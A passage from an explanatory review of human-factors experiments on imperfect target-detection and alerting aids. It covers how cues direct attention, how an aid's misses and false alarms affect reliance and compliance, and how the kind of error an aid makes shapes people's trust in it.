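This helps explain how the same box can both help and harm. A box directs the eyes, and a target-marking aid puts boxes on only some of the objects. People then look at the marked places more reliably, but the box does little to help them judge what is inside it. In the experiment with always-visible pictures, by contrast, the cue helped people with recognition, and they rejected more of the lookalikes.

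Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspected abnormalities on medical scans, is a close parallel to target cueing. In an experiment led by Trafton Drew, people spent much more time on marked areas and less on the rest of the image. AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* quotes Drew as saying that better detection of marked targets was roughly balanced by worse detection of unmarked ones. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*, the researchers' explanation was that marks can "engender a sense of certainty that can lead to incomplete search".

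Marks don't always shorten a search. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports an eye-tracking study of colon scans in which marks led readers to look at polyps sooner but spend longer on each scan. The Israeli radar analysts mentioned earlier also looked longer at marked vehicles, but they skipped marked and unmarked ones equally often. Both groups may have been more reluctant than Drew's participants to stop early, though the tasks differed in other ways.

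Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested early stopping more directly. A red circle either usually marked the target or usually marked something else, and other trials had no circle. When the usually reliable circle fell on something else, people missed more targets and gave up sooner on trials with no target. The usually wrong circle had neither effect, although it was just as conspicuous.

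Like the drone experiment with unreliable cues, this result is hard to explain by capture alone. It is also hard to explain by the idea that people stop because they have already found a target, since the mark here was false and people stopped early without finding anything. They seem to have treated the reliable circle as information about the whole image, so once they had dealt with it, the rest seemed less worth searching. This is close to the explanation based on learned expectations.

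Early quitting can't account for people who look straight at a target and still miss it. Flinders University's *Fire-power for the mind in warfare* (2020) quotes the psychologist Oren Griffiths, who later supervised Nicoll's thesis, as saying that people who miss such targets are just as likely to look at them as people who notice them. Nicoll therefore recorded brain activity as well as eye movements in the second and third overwatch experiments. The method uses images that flicker, producing a brain signal at the same rate. The signal grows when a person attends to the image, even if they are looking elsewhere. Nicoll found that informative and uninformative cues both raised misses in the desktop game, but the patterns of attention differed, so the same miss rate can have more than one cause.

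Griffiths's observation and the letter experiment are compatible if the kind of error depends on the scene. People can easily fail to look at a corner of a large, static display, whereas in an overwatch game a character may walk through the place where the player is already looking. A headset that warned its wearer about areas they had not looked at would help with the static display but not in the game.

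### Why neglect is harder to demonstrate

When an aid points to the wrong object, it directs the person's attention there, and the person makes an error if they fail to reject the object. Missing an unmarked target depends on many more things, including how visible and expected it is, whether the person keeps looking, and whether the task lets them report it. People also miss some targets when there is no cue, so researchers have to compare two miss rates, and the difference may be small.

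Small numbers of participants make this worse. A 76-point fall in accuracy was obvious from 56 trials with a wrong arrow. Suppose instead that a cue lowers detection of a rare target from 72% to 53%, as in the scouting mission, and that each person meets the target only once. An experiment would then need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers need fewer people if the target appears repeatedly, but then participants come to expect it, which may remove the effect the researchers want to measure.

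The large effect of false cues also depends partly on what the cues pointed to. Warden and colleagues used lookalikes that people had to compare with a fading memory. In the 2025 headset experiment, wrong cues pointed to empty ground. Errors rose there too, but people with two cues made errors on only about 5% of trials overall. Wrong cues appeared on about 8% of those trials, so even if they caused every error, people failed on no more than about six in ten of them. An operator should find a box around bare desert easier to dismiss than a box around a truck as long as the launcher, so a failure rate of 79% or 87% shouldn't be assumed for both.

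Laboratory results may understate how often operators in the field miss unmarked targets, because participants usually expect such targets more than operators would. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used eye tracking to study the drawbacks of software marks on medical images when abnormalities are rare. They are rare in breast screening, where several large studies have found no benefit from such software.

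## Experiments comparing an aid's misses with its false alarms

The headset experiments mostly tested wrong cues and missing cues separately, but a designer has to trade one kind of error for the other. A detector scores each object and marks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it miss fewer targets but mark more non-targets. Several experiments have therefore compared aids that miss targets with aids that give a similar number of false alarms.

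### Meyer's hypothesis

Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, argued in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses affect different behaviours. False alarms should lower only compliance, the tendency to act on the aid's marks, because each mark is less likely to be right. Misses should lower only reliance, the tendency to assume there is no target when the aid marks nothing, because the absence of a mark is then weaker evidence.

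Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain the reasoning using the aid's positive predictive value (the share of its marks that are right) and its negative predictive value (the share of its silences that are right). A sensible user should base compliance on the first and reliance on the second.

Error counts are a poor substitute for predictive values. If an aid judges 50 images with a target and 50 without, and makes 10 errors of each kind, both predictive values are 80%. If the false alarms rise to 30, the positive predictive value falls to 57% and the negative predictive value to 67%, because the 10 misses now make up a third of the aid's 30 silences. A sensible person would therefore rely on the silences less, even though the aid misses no more targets. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers have to add false alarms while holding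 the negative predictive value constant.

### Alarms about a drone's gauges

In an experiment that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, pilots steered a simulated drone, looked for targets on the ground and watched four gauges for system failures, with an aid that sounded an alert when it diagnosed a failure. More misses by the aid affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. The evidence that false alarms affected both was statistically weak, and later papers have cited the experiment both for and against that claim.

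In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this experiment with an eye tracker and 39 student pilots. Each pilot faced ten system failures. The false-alarm-prone aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone aid made three misses and one false alarm.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
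|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected under low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

The delays fit Meyer's hypothesis well. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as promptly after an alert as pilots with a perfect aid, while pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid waited four times as long. The looking times fit the hypothesis less well, because pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid watched the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect aid, although their aid rarely missed anything. It did miss one failure, so some extra watching was reasonable.

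Dixon, Wickens and McCarley removed that ambiguity in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007). They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge. To tell whether the gauge was in its safe range, the students had to do arithmetic with numbers that changed every 30 seconds. Of 80 trials, 40 contained a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 and raised 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone aid caught 8 and raised no false alarms. Each was therefore right on 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid was right 56% of the time when it sounded and always right when it stayed silent. These figures were reversed for the miss-prone aid.

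| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as the hypothesis predicts. False alarms hurt the gauge task so badly that students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than students with no aid. They also steered worse, with an average tracking error of 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and 131 or less for the other two groups, although the difference between the two flawed aids was not significant. Dixon and colleagues measured this error only in the seconds before any alarm or failure. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no need to look at the gauge during those seconds, because the aid never missed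 a failure. Dixon and colleagues therefore concluded that false alarms had lowered reliance as well as compliance.

The tracking result could also reflect preparation for an alarm. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds in, and nearly half of those alarms were false. A student who expected an alarm within seconds had good reason to work out the safe range beforehand. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because these students responded slowly when the alarm came. That objection isn't decisive, since students who prepared and then checked could still be slower than students who didn't check. These students also agreed with a correct silence 92% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they trusted the aid when it was silent.

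In either case, the false alarms took attention from the other task. It is still unclear whether they did so by making people doubt the aid when it was silent.

### Separating the two proportions

Wiczorek and colleagues tested this without a second task. In a simulation of luggage screening, sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and decided whether a 3 was present. Before each image, a red cue signaled "threat" or a green cue signaled "no threat". After each answer the students learned whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were equally visible.

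In two of the four groups, 90% of the green cues were right, but the red cues were 95% right in one group and 75% right in the other. Wiczorek and colleagues measured reliance by how much stricter the students' criterion became after a green cue than it was without cues. It became stricter in the group with the more accurate red cues, while the group with the less accurate ones showed no reliance. In the other two groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of the green cues instead, which did not significantly change compliance with the red ones. With about 15 students per group, they could have missed a modest effect.

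So false alarms can lower reliance even when people have no alarms to prepare for. The students were also too sceptical of the cues overall. They would have achieved a d' of 1.93 or 3.03, depending on the group, by repeating the cues, but they reached only about 1.5 and 2.2 with both the cues and the images.

A newer experiment looks more favourable to Meyer. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people manage simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally conspicuous. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. But because both aids were flawed, the comparison shows only that misses harm reliance more than false alarms do, not that false alarms have no effect on reliance. The results are compatible if each type of error mainly affects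 the behaviour that Meyer linked it to, and false alarms also somewhat harm the other behaviour.

### Responses after repeated false alarms

People who hear many false alarms may respond late, check for longer or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the effect was delay. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still accepted 93% of its correct alarms, but took about four times as long to respond to them as students with a perfect aid. They also accepted 35% of its false alarms, so the extra time didn't prevent every error.

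A delay can amount to a miss when the event is short. The gauge failures in the student pilots' flights lasted 30 seconds, and busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds just to look. They missed more than half of the failures, nearly all of which the aid had announced.

*Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* reports that pilots with a simulated missile-warning sensor also reacted more slowly as false alarms became more frequent, though each further increase seemed to matter less. They trusted the sensor less and chose lower levels of automation, but even those who trusted it little preferred to keep some automation on. That seems sensible when the alternative is to watch for missiles unaided. Responding somewhat less readily is sensible too, since a pilot who stops everything else for each alarm neglects other work.

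### Marked houses and unmarked tanks

The gauge experiments involved alarms about a single instrument, whereas a target-marking aid puts many cues on an image at once. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tested this case in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* with 140 participants, 83 of them students and the rest recruited online. The participants searched computer-generated grassland for tanks and clicked on each one they found, with no time limit. An aid put tank-shaped icons over objects.

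For one group, the aid's only errors were misses, so some tanks had no icon. For the other, they were false alarms, so some houses had icons. Everyone used six versions of their aid, which were 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% reliable, and rated their trust after each. They also searched nine scenes without an aid.

The false-alarm-prone aid made people miss more tanks than they did unaided, even when it was only slightly unreliable. The miss-prone aid never did, even when it left three in four tanks unmarked. Monfort and colleagues report that people using the false-alarm-prone aid were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as people using the miss-prone aid, and twice as likely to click on something other than a tank. The harm was greatest for distant tanks. As the aids became less reliable, people using the false-alarm-prone aid spent less time on each scene, while people using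 the miss-prone aid spent more and reported more mental fatigue. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the false icons overwhelmed people and made them give up.

These results are seriously confounded because the false-alarm group had fewer tanks to find. Each version of the aid came with nine scenes and 36 "targets", but the false-alarm group's 36 included the falsely marked houses.

| Reliability | Real tanks, miss group | Icons, miss group | Real tanks, false-alarm group | Icons, false-alarm group |
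|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 70% | 36 | 25 | 25 | 36 |
| 25% | 36 | 9 | 9 | 36 |

At 25% reliability, people in the miss group had an average of four tanks to find per scene, and people in the false-alarm group had one. This difference could explain the false-alarm group's shorter searches even if nobody gave up. Three fewer tanks means three fewer clicks, and if each click takes a second, that saves three seconds out of an average of about 12. The false-alarm group also had less reason to search beyond the icons, since every real tank was marked by an icon.

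The rate of wrong clicks has a similar problem. Monfort and colleagues calculated it as the share of a person's clicks that did not land on a tank, so it can rise when there are fewer tanks even if the person behaves the same way. If someone finds every tank and also clicks on two houses in each set of nine scenes, 5% of their clicks are wrong with 36 tanks and 18% are wrong with 9.

The missed tanks are harder to dismiss. All of them were marked, so people must have overlooked or rejected correct icons, and they did so most where tanks and houses are hardest to tell apart. The Israeli radar analysts likewise selected fewer targets when they knew that two-thirds of the marks were wrong. But people also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and the design can't separate this from the effect of the false icons. A set of scenes with nine correctly marked tanks and no false icons would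 have shown how much rarity contributes. Without that comparison, the factor of four is a poor estimate of how much worse false alarms are than misses.

### Gunners who also control a robot

One of two tank simulations for the US Army produced the opposite result. Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes both. In each, students acted as a gunner guarding the area around the tank, and they also controlled a scouting robot and answered questions over a loudspeaker. A belt with eight vibrating units, usually paired with on-screen icons, showed the direction of hostile soldiers. The gunner also had to report civilians, whose direction was never cued.

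In the first simulation, with 20 students, the cues were always right. They greatly improved detection of hostile soldiers and helped with the robot and the questions. But students reported only 28% of the civilians with cues, compared with 45% without them. As in the scouting mission with the nuclear device, correct cues made people worse at finding what the aid was not designed to mark. The cue could be a vibration at the waist, so a mark covering part of the scene can't fully explain the loss.

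The second simulation compared two aids that were each 60% reliable. Imperfect aids usually stop being worth having when their reliability falls below about 70%. In each drive, the false-alarm-prone aid cued all ten hostile soldiers and gave eight false alarms. The miss-prone aid cued two of the ten and gave no false alarms. Twelve students used each aid.

Neither aid was clearly better overall. Which one worked better depended on attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention, which Chen measured with a questionnaire. Students with low scores found more hostile soldiers and did better with the robot when the aid was false-alarm-prone. Students with high scores found about as many hostile soldiers with either aid, but they did better with the robot and seemed to notice more civilians when the aid was miss-prone. Chen reports that the interaction for civilians was significant,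 but F(1, 16) = 3.6 corresponds to a p value of about 0.08.

Chen concludes that students with low attentional control depended more on the aid. If so, misses would hurt them more than false alarms, because a gunner who only follows the cues finds all ten soldiers with the false-alarm-prone aid but two with the miss-prone one. Following a false alarm only means turning the turret towards an empty field. The pattern makes sense, but dividing 24 people by aid and attentional control leaves about six in each group, so the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to select gunners or thresholds.

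### Trust ratings often miss the difference

In the tank-marking experiment, trust followed reliability similarly in both groups despite the reported gap in performance. Monfort and colleagues infer that people were not fully aware of the harm false icons did. But both aids were wrong equally often by the experiment's count, so similar ratings may be a fair judgement of the aids. Trust ratings also don't measure how an aid affects people's searching.

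Jackson and colleagues also found that misses and false alarms lowered trust about equally. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025) reports that, in the same experiment, trust statistically accounted for the errors' effect on compliance but not on reliance.

 

A single trust score may also combine two attitudes. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that people's trust in an aid's signals is separate from their trust in its silence.

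Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada found in 2023 that the kind of error an aid makes can affect trust in something other than the aid. Fifty people looked for mines in 340 sonar images of the seabed. They gave a first answer, saw advice from a recognition aid and from a supposed human teammate, and then gave a final answer. The teammate's advice was scripted and right 73% of the time. The aid was right about 70% of the time for everyone, but for half of the participants it gave false alarms on 25% of the images and missed mines on about 6%, and for the other half these figures were reversed.

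Trust in the aid fell during the session by about the same amount in both groups, much as Madhavan and colleagues had found with a single adviser. But people whose aid gave few false alarms trusted the teammate more (p = 0.049), and only they grew more confident in themselves. They may have found mines that the aid had missed and credited themselves and the teammate. People in the other group may not have recognised their aid's false alarms, because any vague shape it boxed on the seabed could have been a mine.

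### Why the results conflict

Workload accounts for part of the disagreement. When the student pilots had little else to do, they caught every failure, whichever aid they had. The aid's misses and false alarms harmed their performance only when they were busy. Gunners who also have to drive a robot have less time to search for uncued soldiers than people clicking on tanks with no time limit.

The experiments also differ in how hard it was to check the aid. Rejecting a false alarm took a lot of effort when students had to do arithmetic, but little when a gunner could see that the field was empty. Misses did little harm on open grassland, where people could find the tanks themselves, but would do more in dark or blurred imagery, where people can't.

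An error's conspicuousness probably affects trust more than behaviour. Users may not notice a miss, whereas a false alarm draws their attention. When Jackson and colleagues made the two types of error equally conspicuous, both reduced trust equally. But false alarms lowered reliance in the digit experiment even though feedback exposed both types of error, so conspicuousness can't be the whole explanation.

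The last difference is the target rate. Half of the trials in the gauge and digit experiments contained a target, which made it possible to give two aids equal numbers of opposite errors. Designers rarely have that choice when targets are rare. Take the earlier aid that scans 1,000 patches with ten targets, and move its threshold while keeping its d' at 2.9:

| Threshold | Targets marked, of 10 | False cues | Share of cues that are right |
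|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 | 8 | 46% |
| Original | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Loose | 9.9 | 271 | 3.5% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the original one adds about 21 false cues for each extra target marked, and moving from the original to the loose one adds about 250. If a person needs three seconds to dismiss a false cue, they spend about a minute on false cues for each extra target in the first case and about 12 minutes in the second. An experiment that exchanges one miss for one false alarm is therefore of little help in deciding whether to make either change.

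### Setting the threshold

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a 2007 study of cockpit traffic alerts, concluded that four false alarms for every miss were justified because miss-prone alerts did so much harm. A designer can reasonably choose a looser threshold where people can dismiss a false cue at a glance and would seldom find an unmarked target themselves. A stricter threshold makes sense where checking is slow, other tasks are pressing and people can see most targets without help.

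Some armies may let soldiers adjust the threshold. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting this, because soldiers who fear missing a threat may turn the sensitivity up until false icons far outnumber real ones. Their experiment gives only weak support for where to set the limit, and trust ratings are unlikely to show that a soldier has passed it. Designers need to measure how many targets soldiers find and how long they take at several thresholds, with as few targets and as much other work as in the field.

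## Experiments on aids that fail on targets people find easy

Two aids can miss the same number of targets and leave operators with very different impressions, because some targets are easier for people to spot than others. An operator who sees the software miss a tank in open ground may decide that it is useless, but might forgive it for missing a tank under a camouflage net.

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested whether obvious errors do extra damage to trust. In both studies, people used an automated aid to look for targets on easy and difficult trials. In the first, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

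People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid failed only on those trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. The people who had seen errors on easy trials also performed worse overall, because they lowered their criterion and answered "target" more readily.

In the first study, one aid missed targets only on easy trials, and the other missed them only on difficult trials. Surprisingly, people disagreed more with the first aid than with the second on difficult trials, even though the first aid missed no targets on those trials.

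The lower criterion suggests how this hurt them. Someone who has seen an aid miss an obvious target will stop trusting its silence and start reporting doubtful objects. But on difficult trials this aid's silence was always right, so every "target" answer that contradicted it was a false alarm. The same shift is harder to explain when the aid's errors are false alarms, since people would naturally respond to those by demanding more evidence before accepting a mark. Perhaps people went back to their own judgement and guessed "target" more often than they would have with an aid they trusted.

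### Two aids that each miss 15 targets

Suppose a set of images contains 100 targets, 80 easy and 20 hard. People searching without help find 98% of the easy targets and 40% of the hard ones. Aid A misses 15 easy targets and aid B misses 15 hard ones, so each marks 85 of the 100. Assume also that people search the whole image and accept every correct cue.

| | No aid | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
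| Easy targets without a cue | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| Hard targets without a cue | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Targets that person and aid both miss | 13.6 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Aid's misses that the person notices | – | 14.7 | 6 |

With aid A, the person has to find 15 easy targets alone and overlooks 2% of them, or 0.3 on average. With aid B, the person has to find 15 hard targets alone and overlooks 60% of them, or 9 on average. Aid A is far more useful, although the two aids have the same hit rate, because it finds the hard targets that people tend to miss.

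The last row shows why people may still prefer aid B. If nobody tells them where the targets were, they notice that the aid missed one only when they find it themselves. They will notice nearly 15 errors by aid A and 6 by aid B, so aid A looks more than twice as bad. Aid B's other 9 errors are the most damaging, because the person misses those targets too, but they have no effect on trust because they go unnoticed.

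People could lose a good deal of trust in aid A before it became the worse choice. If they disregard a share r of its cues and rely on their own eyes for those targets, the expected number of missed targets is 0.3 + 13.3r. This reaches 9, the number they would be expected to miss if they fully trusted aid B, when r is about 0.65. The calculation leaves out false alarms, and the lower criterion in the 2006 studies would have hurt performance by increasing them.

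The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that people search the unmarked ground. If they never do, they miss 15 targets with either aid. If they search half of it, they miss about 7.7 with aid A and 12 with aid B. Some distrust of aid A is therefore useful. People should rely less on the absence of a mark, because they can easily find the targets aid A misses, but should still comply with its marks.

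### When an obvious error is good evidence

A person who loses more trust when an aid errs on an easy target may be reasoning correctly from the false assumption that machines fail the way people do. A human colleague who fails at easy tasks will usually do worse at hard ones. If the same were true of machines, missing an easy target would be much stronger evidence of a bad aid than missing a hard one.

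For example, suppose that a new aid is equally likely to be good or poor. A good aid misses 1% of easy targets and 25% of hard ones, and a poor aid misses 20% and 60%. A single miss on an easy target raises the probability that the aid is poor from 50% to 95%, while a single miss on a hard target raises it only to 71%. On these assumptions, someone whose trust fell equally after either miss would be making a mistake.

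Aid A doesn't fit the assumption that an aid finds the same targets hard as a person does. It misses 19% of the easy targets and none of the hard ones, whereas the poor aid in the example would mark all 20 hard targets less than once in 50 million attempts. Anyone who knew aid A's full record would have to accept that its difficulties differ from a person's. But people see its misses on easy targets clearly and find only 40% of the hard targets themselves, so without feedback they often can't tell whether its mark on a doubtful shape was right.

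Most research has not been designed to show how often real detectors resemble aid A. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, reviewed work on how hard particular tasks are for people and for AI systems, and concluded that researchers had estimated the two separately. They proposed an experiment to compare both under the same conditions. A detector trained on summer imagery might miss a truck on snow that anyone could see, and a detector that uses infrared might mark a person who is invisible in a colour photograph. Fog, or a target only a few pixels wide, can defeat both people and detectors.

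People seem inclined to assume that machines resemble them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose in decision problems when acting for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Because the problems involved choices rather than tests of ability, the result supports the idea of a general habit but does not show that people make the same assumption about target detection.

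The assumption can also lead people to trust an aid too much. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposite effects of making an aid's task harder. People who find the task harder may depend on the aid more, even when they could do better alone. But the aid also makes more errors, and people who notice them depend on it less. With aid B, the second effect would be weak because people overlook most of its errors. They would depend on it most in the difficult images, where it misses three targets in four.

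### Camouflaged soldiers at Fort Sill

How far trust falls after an error presumably also depends on what people expected beforehand. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, and her colleagues studied this with photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the method. Students saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each and had to say whether each contained a soldier. About half contained one soldier, in varying degrees of camouflage. The students' aid was a "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It showed a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent", but did not show where the soldier was.

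Before they began, the students predicted that the aid would make about 14 errors on 200 slides (93% correct), although the instructions told them that it was not perfect. Other students, who expected to see the previous participant's answers instead, predicted about 46 errors (77% correct).

In one version of the task, the students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They knew it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. The researchers measured errors with a statistic from signal detection theory, which was 0.27 on slides where the aid was wrong and 0.13 on slides where it was right. They concluded that the students were more likely to misuse the aid, by following it when it was wrong, than to disuse it, by ignoring it when it was right.

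That comparison can't establish misuse. Following a fallible aid almost every time would produce a very large gap between the two figures, but it may also be the most accurate policy, as with the pilots who followed wrong cues. A more telling result is that the students relied no more on the accurate aids than on the inaccurate ones, although the researchers had told them the difference.

In another version, the students answered before seeing the aid's answer. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students could then earn $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Even among those who learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own.

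Dzindolet and colleagues argue that the two versions gave different results because people follow advice only when it arrives before they have thought about the slide. This is plausible, but the versions also measured different things. One counted errors slide by slide, and the other recorded a single choice about whose work should earn a reward.

The students' written reasons suggest that they considered more than accuracy when choosing between the aid and themselves. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt they should earn a reward by their own work, and one wrote that this seemed more "fair". Students working with a human aid gave such moral reasons more often (44%) than students working with the contrast detector (17%). The stakes were also tiny. If a student is right on 80% of slides and the aid on 90%, choosing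 the aid raises the expected winnings from $4.00 to $4.50 in cafeteria credit. Many people would give up 50 cents to be judged on their own performance, but a soldier deciding whether to trust an aid on patrol would have far more at stake.

In another experiment from 2000, the same researchers found that students ignored the aid somewhat less when they learned of its better performance after each slide, at the end of the session or both.

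### The "perfect automation" schema

In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) report three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but when making decisions they were more likely to disregard a good automated aid than a good human one. The researchers explained this by a "perfect automation" schema, the belief that machines hardly ever make errors. People who hold this belief notice and remember a machine's errors because they don't expect them.

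Students expected the contrast detector to make 14 errors on 200 slides and another student to make 46. An aid that is right on 80% of the slides makes 40 errors. That record could therefore disappoint people who thought it came from software and mildly impress people who thought it came from a person.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, because the students had been too optimistic. A person who lowers their estimate from 93% to 80% after seeing many errors has learned correctly. The schema predicts that trust in a machine falls further than its record justifies, or at least further than trust in a person with the same record. The students' greater neglect of automated aids is some evidence for this, but the "human" aid was the previous participant, in effect a novice. People might react quite differently to an experienced image analyst's errors.

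The schema also doesn't explain by itself why errors on easy targets should lower trust more than errors on hard ones. A person who expects perfection should be just as surprised when the aid misses a camouflaged soldier as when it misses one standing in the open. The difference could arise because people notice more of the easy errors, or because they think they would have done better themselves. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives some support to the second explanation, since an aid's failure lowered trust slightly more when the person had already got the answer right alone.

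Merritt, Unnerstall, Lee and Huber later developed the first questionnaire to measure the schema directly, in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. It covers high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or is no good. All-or-none thinking matters more for the original theory because it implies a collapse in trust, whereas high expectations alone could lead to a moderate correction.

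In three later studies, people with higher expectations trusted the machine more, but all-or-none thinking was not related to trust. Two of the studies used a simulated robot, and the third asked F-16 pilots about a system that automatically keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground. The link between expectations and trust gives the theory only limited support, because people who expect good performance are likely to report more trust anyway, and the theory is about how trust changes after an error. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) moved the questionnaire closer to that idea. It describes the schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure.

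By then the schema itself was in dispute. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues point out that earlier research supported it and more recent research contradicted it. They gave people a simulated medical X-ray task with support described as coming from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The experiments with the Fort Sill slides had not included a human expert. If people expect more of a machine than of a fellow student but less than of a specialist, they are ranking advisers rather than assuming that machines are perfect.

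Expectations of automation have probably changed as well. The Cameron University students used the contrast detector around 2000, when few of them could have used software that recognised anything in a photograph. Most people have now encountered AI systems that are impressive one moment and wrong the next, which should make it harder to regard automation as either perfect or broken.

### Explaining why the aid errs

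*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three more studies that used the slides of soldiers. Students again initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust in the aid and reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

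An explanation can help people predict which of the aid's answers are wrong. For instance, someone who knows that the routine looks for contrast might doubt a "present" on a slide with sharp shadows and believe it on an evenly lit slide. This makes trust more specific, in Lee and See's sense, and should improve accuracy. But an explanation can instead merely excuse the errors, so that they no longer seem like signs of a bad aid. This raises trust across all slides, including those where the aid is wrong.

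The explanation raised trust even in aids that didn't deserve it, which suggests that it worked at least partly by leading people to excuse the aid's errors. To test whether it also helps people judge when to trust the aid, researchers could compare how often people agree with the aid on slides where the explanation gives them reason to expect an error and on slides where it doesn't. If it helps, agreement will fall on the first kind and rise on the second. If agreement rises on both, the explanation has only made people more forgiving of errors.

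Madhavan and colleagues also recommended giving people specific information about an aid's limits, so that they could compare its accuracy with their own. For aid A, this would mean telling operators that it often misses targets in plain view but marks hidden ones well. A statement that the aid "may sometimes miss targets" would be true of both A and B and would not help operators use either. Displays that show an aid's reliability on each image are meant to do something similar, but people have to understand how the figure relates to their own abilities.

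### Recent work on errors that look obvious

Later papers often treat the 2006 result as established. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper about shape categorisation, cites both Madhavan's and Dzindolet's groups for the claim that failures on easy tasks do more harm to trust and reliance because people notice them more. Its own experiments varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability, not which trials the aid got wrong. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared patterns of AI error. Frequent citation therefore adds less support for the 2006 result than it might appear to.

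Interest in the question has grown because current AI systems fail at some things that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They recruited 577 US adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Before each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed.

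Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, wrote the instructions and received $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

| | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One failure in ten | $0.27 |
| Three failures in ten | $0.24 |
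| Five failures in ten | $0.21 |
| Failures on the simplest diagrams | $0.23 |
| Failures on the most complex diagrams | $0.25 |

Each additional failure lowered bids by about 1.5 cents, but bids did not differ significantly between simple and complex diagrams. The estimated difference was about one cent, with a standard error of one cent. A large penalty for easy errors is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with a penalty of up to about 3 cents, roughly the effect of two extra failures.

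Bids were also a rather insensitive measure. A 90% chance of winning $0.50 is worth $0.45, and a 50% chance is worth $0.25. Participants who took the demonstration at face value should therefore have lowered their bids by 20 cents between one failure and five, but the actual drop was 6 cents. If such a large difference in reliability had so little effect on bids, they could easily fail to show the effect of a subtler difference in the kind of error.

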